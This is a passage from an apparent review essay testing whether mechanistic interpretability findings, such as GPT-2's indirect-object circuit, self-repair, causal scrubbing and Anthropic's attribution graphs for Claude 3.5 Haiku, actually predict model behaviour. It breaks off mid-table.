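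A wrong carry by itself shifts a digit by one, so the size of an error offers another check. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports this pattern in a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. The model answers 89% of problems correctly, and the wrong digits in its other answers are almost always off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also finds errors in language-model addition that don't fit this pattern and attributes them to a separate kind of failure. Both papers classify errors that had already occurred, so the results suggest where to look for a fault but don't test a prediction.

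### Three-letter acronyms

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used a circuit to explain errors they had already found. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", GPT-2 Small should continue with "O". Activation patching identified the three attention heads that matter most for predicting this letter. They appear to attend to the third word and copy its initial.

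García-Carrasco and colleagues then used a gradient search to find 1,000 cases where replacing the third word made the model answer wrongly. By their measure, words beginning with A were six times more likely to appear among these failures than in the original data, and words beginning with S were three times more likely. Head 10.10, one of the three heads, contributed most to the errors by raising the score of "Q".

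None of this follows from the description of the heads, since a head that copies initials should copy A as well as it copies O. One could now predict from the finding about "Q" that the model will tend to output "Q" when it fails on other words beginning with A or S, but García-Carrasco and colleagues derived the finding from the failures themselves and did not test it on a fresh set. The search kept only failures, so their figures do not give an error rate. If the model were wrong on 2% of words beginning with A and 0.2% of the rest, A would be heavily overrepresented among the failures even though the model nearly always got such words right.

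A black-box search would have been easy here, because García-Carrasco and colleagues varied only one word and drew it from a fixed list of nouns. Running the model on every noun in the list and counting the wrong answers would have shown which initials the model gets wrong most often, and how often. They argue that trying every combination of words becomes impractical as texts get longer, but this test didn't require that.

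## What the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 predicted, and what happened

García-Carrasco and colleagues started from errors in GPT-2 small and used a circuit to explain them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead traced a circuit in the same model on sentences it handled well, then used the circuit to write sentences that should cause errors. A later group tested this account of the circuit on similar sentences and found that the circuit succeeded where the account implied it should fail.

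The task is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and with the two names in either order. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

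That figure compares only the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, with the rest spread over all other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task. A stricter scoring rule, such as requiring the correct name to rank first among all tokens, would explain the difference.

### How the circuit picks a name

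Wang and colleagues summarized the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove every name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name.

GPT-2 does this mainly with three groups of attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads contribute to the same record by a different route. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads read the record and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads that take over the copying if researchers ablate the name-mover heads.

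Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the subject's name. The isolated circuit reached 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

The "remove" step is less literal than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where in the sentence that name first stood. To separate them, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With the position signal reversed and the name signal intact, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With the position signal intact and a random name in the other signal, it fell only to 2.45. They approximated all six combinations they tried by

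logit difference ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The formula summarizes these measurements, so its fit to them is not a test. But it does show that the circuit mostly suppresses a place in the sentence and only partly a particular name.

### Repeating the other name

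If the model distinguishes the two names by detecting that one is repeated, it should do worse when both are repeated. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. As a control, they used the subject's name in the inserted sentence instead.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Subject scored above the correct name |
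|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject mentioned once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object mentioned once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The error rate rose about 33-fold. At a logit difference of 3.55, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the subject's, but at 1.23 it is only about 3.4 times as probable. The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not cause the errors.

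The test would have been stricter with a third version of the middle sentence, "She had a good day," which also refers to Mary but doesn't repeat her name. If the repeated name caused the errors, they should disappear in this version. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Some people who didn't know about the circuit would have predicted the opposite, since language models often repeat words that are already common in the text, and another "Mary" might therefore make "Mary" more likely. Others might have noticed from ordinary examples that the model picks the name that has appeared less often, which gives the same prediction as the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that the examples are simple enough to find without the circuit, given enough effort. One of them, using the circuit, found them after about an hour of thought. The prediction gets the middle grade for timing.

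The prediction was right about the direction of the change but didn't specify its size. Taken literally, the algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. If the model then chose between them at random, it would prefer the subject in about half the sentences, but it did so in fewer than a quarter. These results already suggested that the three-step description was incomplete. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their analysis didn't cover this, because neither the original sentences nor those used for ablation repeat a second name.

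### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani and colleagues (2024) examined prompts in which the indirect object appears twice (DoubleIO) or three times (TripleIO). Taken literally, the algorithm fails on both, because no name occurs only once. If every extra mention added to the suppression, the algorithm would do even worse on TripleIO, because it would suppress "Mary" more than "John" and return the wrong name.

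The circuit still favored the indirect object on both sets. Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts and found that they contained every head of the original circuit. The connections between heads overlapped with the original ones by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO.

Nainani and colleagues attribute the success to a mechanism they call S2 hacking. The S-inhibition heads attend disproportionately to S2, the second mention of the subject, even when another name is also repeated. The signal they pass on therefore mainly suppresses "John", so the model can still answer "Mary" although that name is repeated too.

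The formula for the two signals gives a rough idea of how a partial preference would work, if each repeated name sends a signal in proportion to the attention it receives. With an even split, the signals would cancel and the logit difference would be zero. If the heads gave 70% of this attention to the second "John" and 30% to the second "Mary", the net signal against "John" would be 0.4, and the logit difference would be 0.4 × (2.31 + 0.99) ≈ 1.3. The 70/30 split is invented, so the result's closeness to the measured 1.23 is not evidence for the mechanism. Researchers could test the mechanism by measuring the attention on each new sentence and using it to forecast the logit difference.

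S2 hacking is an explanation of a success that Nainani and colleagues had already observed, so it has not yet passed a test of this kind. It has some independent support from *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which examines the indirect-object task in six models. The study identifies a small part of the activations at S2, and another at the last token, that carry the information needed for the answer. It then removes these parts and measures how well the model still ranks the names, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the S2 part lowered the score to 0.52, while removing the last-token part lowered it only to 0.83. In the other five models, removing the S2 part alone left scores of 0.76 to 0.88. GPT-2 small therefore seems to depend unusually heavily on S2, and S2 hacking may not explain how larger models handle repeated names.

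The isolated circuit also has an advantage over the full model on these prompts. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as heads at particular positions, and it includes the duplicate-detecting heads only where they act on the subject. To isolate the circuit, researchers fix those heads at their average activation everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", so the circuit has little means of detecting that "Mary" is a duplicate. In the full model, the heads remain active at every position and can send a competing signal. The isolated circuit's success is therefore weaker evidence about the full model's behavior than it might appear.

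### Whether the two results conflict

An error rate of 23.4% means that the full model still preferred the correct name in 76.6% of the sentences with a repeated indirect object. Wang and colleagues saw this as a large loss compared with the model's near-perfect performance on ordinary sentences. Nainani and colleagues saw the same behavior as a surprising success, because the algorithm they started from should not work at all on these sentences.

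The two groups also measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured the error rates of the full model. Nainani and colleagues base their case largely on the isolated circuit and on how many heads and connections the new circuits share with the old one. A high overlap does not imply a low error rate, because the same heads can produce a weaker preference for the right name.

The prediction that errors would increase was weaker than the prediction that no name would remain. The first requires only that duplicate detection play some part in the choice. The second requires the model to treat every duplicate alike. That premise was false, because the S-inhibition heads respond to both repeated names, but not equally.

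### Which parts, and what they compute

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* divides a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm and its location in the network. For the indirect-object task, the proposed algorithm is to remove every repeated name and output the one left over, and its location is the circuit, a set of heads and the connections between them. The results on DoubleIO and TripleIO refuted the algorithm as a general description of what the circuit computes, but they did not refute the circuit itself, because the model still used the same heads.

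The distinction matters for prediction because someone who knew all 26 heads but not what they compute could not have said whether a DoubleIO prompt would yield "John" or "Mary". The prediction came from the algorithm, so the circuit's survival doesn't make the prediction correct.

The overlap figures also make the list of parts look more settled than it is. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for ordinary sentences on which the isolated circuit behaves least like the full model. It combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 others that supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit, then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. For a published circuit that completes years, the figures were 2.09 and 5.31.

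Many of the worst cases involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations could come from a sentence with a different place and object. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the ablation. Still, a forecast based on the circuit alone could be wrong about such sentences even if the algorithm were correct.

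The number of heads needed depends on the threshold and the training run. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and searches for the smallest set of heads that can account for the change in answer. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9, and no pair of heads scores above 0.466. At a threshold of 0.95, the smallest set found has four heads, while five versions of the model trained from other random seeds need only two or three. These results support the central role of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, but a prediction that depends on particular heads may not hold even for another model with the same architecture.

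### Later revisions of the algorithm

Two re-analyses have kept many of the heads but revised the account of what they compute. Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined features at the second mention and found that the signal instead records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". In a sentence containing "John and Mary", it would mark a later "John" as a repeat of the name before "and". With only two names, this is enough to identify the other one.

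In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that the model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the subject or the indirect object came first. Both groups used the same important name-mover head, but it received very different signals in each.

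When the subject comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", which causes the name-mover head to attend to "Kelly". The circuit here works partly by selecting the right name as well as by eliminating the wrong one. When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and check the descriptions of these signals, and they call the interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

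Their result also means that the 100% overlap in heads doesn't establish that a head does the same thing on ordinary and DoubleIO prompts, since it can receive different signals when the names change places. Wording can matter as well as name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small has different circuits for two groups of templates on another task, subject-verb agreement. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

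Franco and colleagues' account suggests a new behavioral prediction. If the model partly finds "Kelly" by her position in the pair of names, mentioning her a second time should cause fewer errors when she is the second name than when she is the first. The 23.4% error rate reported by Wang and colleagues is not broken down by name order. Comparing the error rates for the two orders would test the prediction, if both sets used the same templates and inserted sentences.

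## Circuit accounts that stricter tests overturned

The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit do most of the copying, so removing them should eliminate much of the correct name's lead over the subject's name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lead changes by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. A prediction based only on what the three heads write would therefore have been wrong.

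A circuit account can fail a stricter test because it leaves out parts, overstates what a part does, or describes one algorithm when another fits the same network equally well.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. A component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to a token's score, may therefore not predict what happens when the component is removed. Without self-repair, removing a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's score should lower that score by 0.5, or by more if later components also relied on the head.

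McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer usually does less damage than expected from its direct effect on the output. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts that it could complete correctly, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured the score of the model's original answer. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it.

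In the examples McGrath and colleagues studied, a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was removed, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that had raised it was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had added 1.0 lowered the score by only about 0.3.

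The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads. Chinchilla's compensation was also regular on these prompts. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. A corrected forecast that the damage would be a fixed fraction of the direct effect might therefore have worked at that layer.

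Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. On average, later components partly repaired the loss of many heads, but the fraction repaired varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost no repair, and sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head made the correct token more likely. Rushing and Nanda say that their data immediately falsify a rule such as "later components repair 70% of the direct effect of all late heads".

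They had expected heads and MLPs to do nearly all the repair, but part of it came from normalization. Before a model computes its token scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

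Suppose the correct token scores 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also found neurons that counteract a head's output, and do so less after the head is removed. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

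These findings cast more doubt on forecasts of an ablation's effects than on the search for circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation still identifies most of the important ones. But it may misclassify borderline components, and the size of the damage does not reliably indicate what a component did in the intact model.

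### Can researchers predict the repair?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that components that seem to switch on after an ablation are "counterweights" that were already opposing the ablated component. When ablation removes that component, the opposition disappears too.

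They tested the idea on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of their signal. A value of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. They claim that another component's support for the correct verdict then follows a straight line:

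support = own contribution + γλ

A counterweight has a negative γ. If its own contribution is 1 and γ is −3, its support is −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is removed, and 4 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it appears to compensate when the signal is removed or reversed.

The core neurons could influence 81 neurons and other directions, and 68 of these had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of the 68 were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core signal. Lines fitted to the results at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This was an easy test, because the new strengths lay between the fitted ones and other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well. The linear fit also fails beyond −1, where the response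 levels off.

Ahmad and colleagues came closer to a forecast from the mechanism in another result, where they used the weights alone to calculate how closely a core neuron's output matches what each other direction reads. Within each model, this measure correlated with the size of the slope at between 0.55 and 0.82. It ranks the directions by how strongly they respond, but doesn't predict whether a direction will oppose or reinforce the core signal. The main experiments cover one narrow task, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. It is still unknown whether the variation on ordinary text would disappear if researchers controlled the strength of each ablation in the same way.

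Opposition of this kind also occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is larger. Removing a layer from such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. This pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

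Gong and colleagues looked for those backup heads by measuring how much each head's ablation changed the output, first with the name-mover heads in place and then without them. They ranked heads by the increase. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Adding the top-ranked heads to the circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

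This method finds backups only after the removal. Gong and colleagues prove that backups sometimes can't be predicted from measurements of each component in the intact model, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

### Causal scrubbing

An account may include the right parts and still be wrong about what they do. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test all the claims in an account at once. It treats an account as a list of permitted swaps. If a head matters only because it records whether a text contains a question mark, then its output on one text with a question mark should be as good as its output on any other. The test proceeds in four steps:

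1. The researchers write down which parts of the network matter and which property of the input each part carries.
2. They choose an input and note its correct answer.
3. For each part that matters, they pick another input at random that has the same value of the stated property. For the remaining parts, they pick any input.
4. They run the network with each part's activation taken from its substitute input, and measure the loss.

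If the account is right, the loss should stay about the same over many repetitions. For an induction circuit, the previous-token head's output at "Dursley" could come from any text with "Mrs" just before that position.

One of the first tests concerned a small transformer that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, also use as an example. It has three layers with two heads each, and it decides whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. The researchers thought that two heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. They scored each version of the account by

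loss recovered = 1 − (loss after swaps − normal loss) / (loss with shuffled answers − normal loss)

The normal loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled answers was 4.30.

| Version of the account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and a third checks the order | 88% |
| The two counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
| The counting heads get this information from one particular first-layer head | 88% |
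| The most detailed version, with claims about how the model represents the information | 72% |

The researchers made the first revision after noticing that a counting head treated strings as unbalanced if they began with a closing bracket, even when the counts were equal. Such strings can never be balanced, so the extra check is useful, but the original account had missed it. Other mismatches remained after the revision. For example, the same head often pushed the model toward "unbalanced" on strings that passed both of its supposed tests and failed only the third head's.

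The percentages are less impressive than they look. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", whatever the string, would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% recovery under the formula. The first version of the account barely beats this constant guess, and the most detailed version does worse. The researchers later agreed that they should have reported the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful because the swapped network remains very confident, so each error adds a lot to its loss. They expected that rescaling its outputs would let it do much better than the constant guess.

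The standard account of induction heads did worse than the bracket account. One of the method's developers later gave rough figures of 20% for induction and 50% for brackets, although 50% is lower than any figure in the table, and added, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The low score for induction suggests that the heads depend on more of the context than the [A][B] … [A] rule describes. Scherlis's replication at Redwood also suggests this, since the simple rule left part of the heads' effect unexplained.

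An account can also score high despite an error. If the property it names nearly always occurs together with the one the network actually uses, most swaps will preserve both. The first version of the account missed the check on the first bracket, and this could not be inferred from its score of 88%. The method also can't test a claim about a property that only one input in the dataset has, because there is nothing to swap.

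### Statistical tests of six circuits

Causal scrubbing produces a score but no threshold for passing. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out three statistical tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- **Preserved behavior.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score better than the other.
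- **Localization.** After researchers disable the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should change its performance more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had written into networks by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers: the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit, one that completes years, and one that completes the documentation of Python functions. The handwritten circuits behaved as expected. None of the other four passed every test, though the induction circuit passed two and the Python documentation circuit passed minimality.

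The tests are demanding, and a circuit that fails one can still be useful. For example, a circuit that always scores slightly below the full model fails the first test even if it gives the same answers. All four circuits were far better than random parts of the network, and two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. Failing the localization test matters more for prediction, because it means components outside the circuit still carry information about the task.

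Passing a test is also limited evidence for a circuit. In each test, researchers assume the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against that, so a circuit can pass because they tried too few examples.

### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm networks learn for group multiplication, a rule for combining any two members of a set to produce a third. For example, the set could be the 120 possible shuffles of five cards, since performing one shuffle after another always gives the same result as some single shuffle. A small network trained on part of the table of combinations can learn to fill in the rest.

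Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. If ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, then

score of answer c ∝ tr(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. With the simplest choice of matrices, this sum counts how many cards c puts in the same place as the combined shuffle. The correct answer scores 5, and an answer with two cards exchanged scores 3.

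*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the network instead sorts shuffles into classes called cosets. One coset contains every shuffle that moves the card in position 1 to position 3. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves the card in position 3 to position 5, the combination must move the card in position 1 to position 5. Only 24 of the 120 shuffles do so, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one possible answer.

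The outputs may not settle which account is right. A network that gave each answer one point for every card that answer places correctly would also score the right answer 5 and the near miss 3, without multiplying any matrices. The coset account predicts that a hidden neuron will respond identically when researchers replace one shuffle with another from the same class. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this, and implies instead that the hidden layer contains the entries of the product matrix. Stander and colleagues argued that the evidence for matrix multiplication is also compatible with the coset account.

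In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) moved toward merging the two earlier accounts. They described structure in the networks that both earlier groups had missed, and used that description to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. For five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. For the other 55%, either the description is incomplete or the proof is too loose. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The guarantee is a prediction about behavior derived from the weights, though for a network this small it is easy to measure the exact accuracy by checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

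### Several accounts of one network

Further study may not always narrow the candidate explanations to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough that a computer can list every candidate. It started from candidate algorithms and searched each network for activations that could implement them. Several different algorithms passed the usual causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different sets of activations.

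Having several surviving accounts matters for prediction only where they disagree about some input or intervention. The study raises the possibility that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it predicts behavior and allows control. But accounts that agree on every input a small network can receive may disagree about what happens when a researcher edits the network, and a large model receives many inputs on which nobody has compared the accounts.

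### Revising an account after it fails

One could reply that accounts improve by being tested and revised, and two of these cases support that. For the missing first-bracket check, scrubbing let the researchers confirm that the revised account was better. For card shuffles, the later description yielded guarantees that the earlier ones did not.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote in retrospect that the method's main contribution was negative results, which led Redwood Research to abandon its interpretability work a few months later. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. This is a high standard, and an incomplete account can still predict some errors, as the indirect-object circuit did when Wang and colleagues repeated the second name.

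A revised account still needs a test other than the one that prompted the revision. The comment with the rough scores proposes judging explanations by their uses, such as whether they help someone write inputs that fool the model. The scrubbing experiments on the bracket checker could not show this because they used randomly generated strings, on which the model was right 99.99% of the time. Even a perfect score would not have shown which strings the model gets wrong.

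## Swapping concepts inside a traced computation

In most of the tests so far, researchers removed or scrambled part of a network and recorded how much worse it did. In a swap test, they predict a particular new answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first work out "Texas" and then "Austin". If it does, and researchers replace its representation of Texas with its representation of California, it should answer "Sacramento".

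Predicting that the model will say "Sacramento" is harder to get right by accident than predicting that it will stop saying "Austin". Almost any large disturbance can make a model lose "Austin", so that result is consistent with many explanations of how the model found the answer. If an edit merely erased the state and the model then picked at random from the other 49 state capitals, it would say "Sacramento" about 2% of the time. The edit also shouldn't produce "Sacramento" in a model that had memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Steering toward a feature's label is a looser test, because the prediction is usually only that the output will shift toward some topic.

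The prediction depends on four premises:

1. The features that researchers edit carry the state.
2. The next step works on whichever state it receives.
3. No other route carries the original answer strongly enough to win.
4. The rest of the network can still process the edited activations.

An early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which a player traps lines of the opponent's discs and flips them, so the legal moves depend on the colors of the discs on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. They found that probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, then edited the activations to change the state of one square. If the model uses this internal board, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered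 board. Measured against those moves, its predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported that seven language models trained on Othello all represent the board, with accuracies of up to 99%. That result doesn't show whether the models use this representation to choose their moves.

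### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Researchers knew which intermediate concept to look for with Othello, but with ordinary text they first have to find out which concepts the model uses. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

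The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the MLPs to get a replacement model, which has 30 million features for Haiku.

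The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the research model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same next token on 50% of these prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the copy and the original, as error terms that they can't interpret. They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the original model's values. The outputs for that prompt then match exactly, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

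contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these contributions as edges. Because a full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand, such as several about Texas.

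Matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues test it by editing features in that model. They hold activations at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of the edits but did not preregister their hypotheses, so their predictions get the middle grade for timing.

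### From Texas to California

For the question about Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues found a set of California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then ran the Dallas prompt again, inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" was evidently too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer.

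Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with a few other places. Those that were not U.S. states required stronger injections. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit, which would mean the second premise holds only approximately outside the United States. They present these swaps as individual examples and do not report a success rate over a larger set.

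In another experiment, Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. But the swap began to work only when the synonym features were set to about four times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the reported experiment used six times. Edits this strong show that the features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the features do so at their ordinary level.

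One feature in Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). If the model finds the year by adding these two numbers, replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 should change the final digit to 8. The replacement changed the model's output from 1995 to 1998, as predicted.

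Suppressing a feature without replacing it does not lead to such a definite prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. They caution against reading much into these numbers.

### Planned rhymes

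Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". They had set out to show that the model writes word by word and finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Instead, the graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

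The discovery of planning therefore contradicted the researchers' expectation, and they then used it to predict the effect of an edit. If the features at the line break represent a planned ending, changing them there should change both the last word and the words leading up to it.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they also injected a feature for "green" from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Injecting the feature at other tokens didn't change the final word, so the feature doesn't simply make the model more likely to say "green" wherever it is active.

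In a larger test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. It is unclear how strictly they counted, because one line they print as a success ends in "a timid hare", which shows the effect of injecting "rabbit" but does not contain the predicted word.

The 70% figure measures what happens when researchers insert a plan, not how often the model makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan.

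It would have been hard to tell with a black-box method whether the model normally chooses an ending before it writes the line. Good rhymes could come from either planning or improvisation, and if the model ended a line with "green" when asked, that would not show how it normally chooses endings. The researchers had expected improvisation.

### Names the model does not recognize

The third case is about whether the model answers at all. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it replies that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, but an unfamiliar name doesn't activate those features.

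If this is right, turning the known-answer features on or off should switch the model between answering and declining. Lindsey and colleagues tried several edits.

| Question | Edit | Expected result | Observed result |
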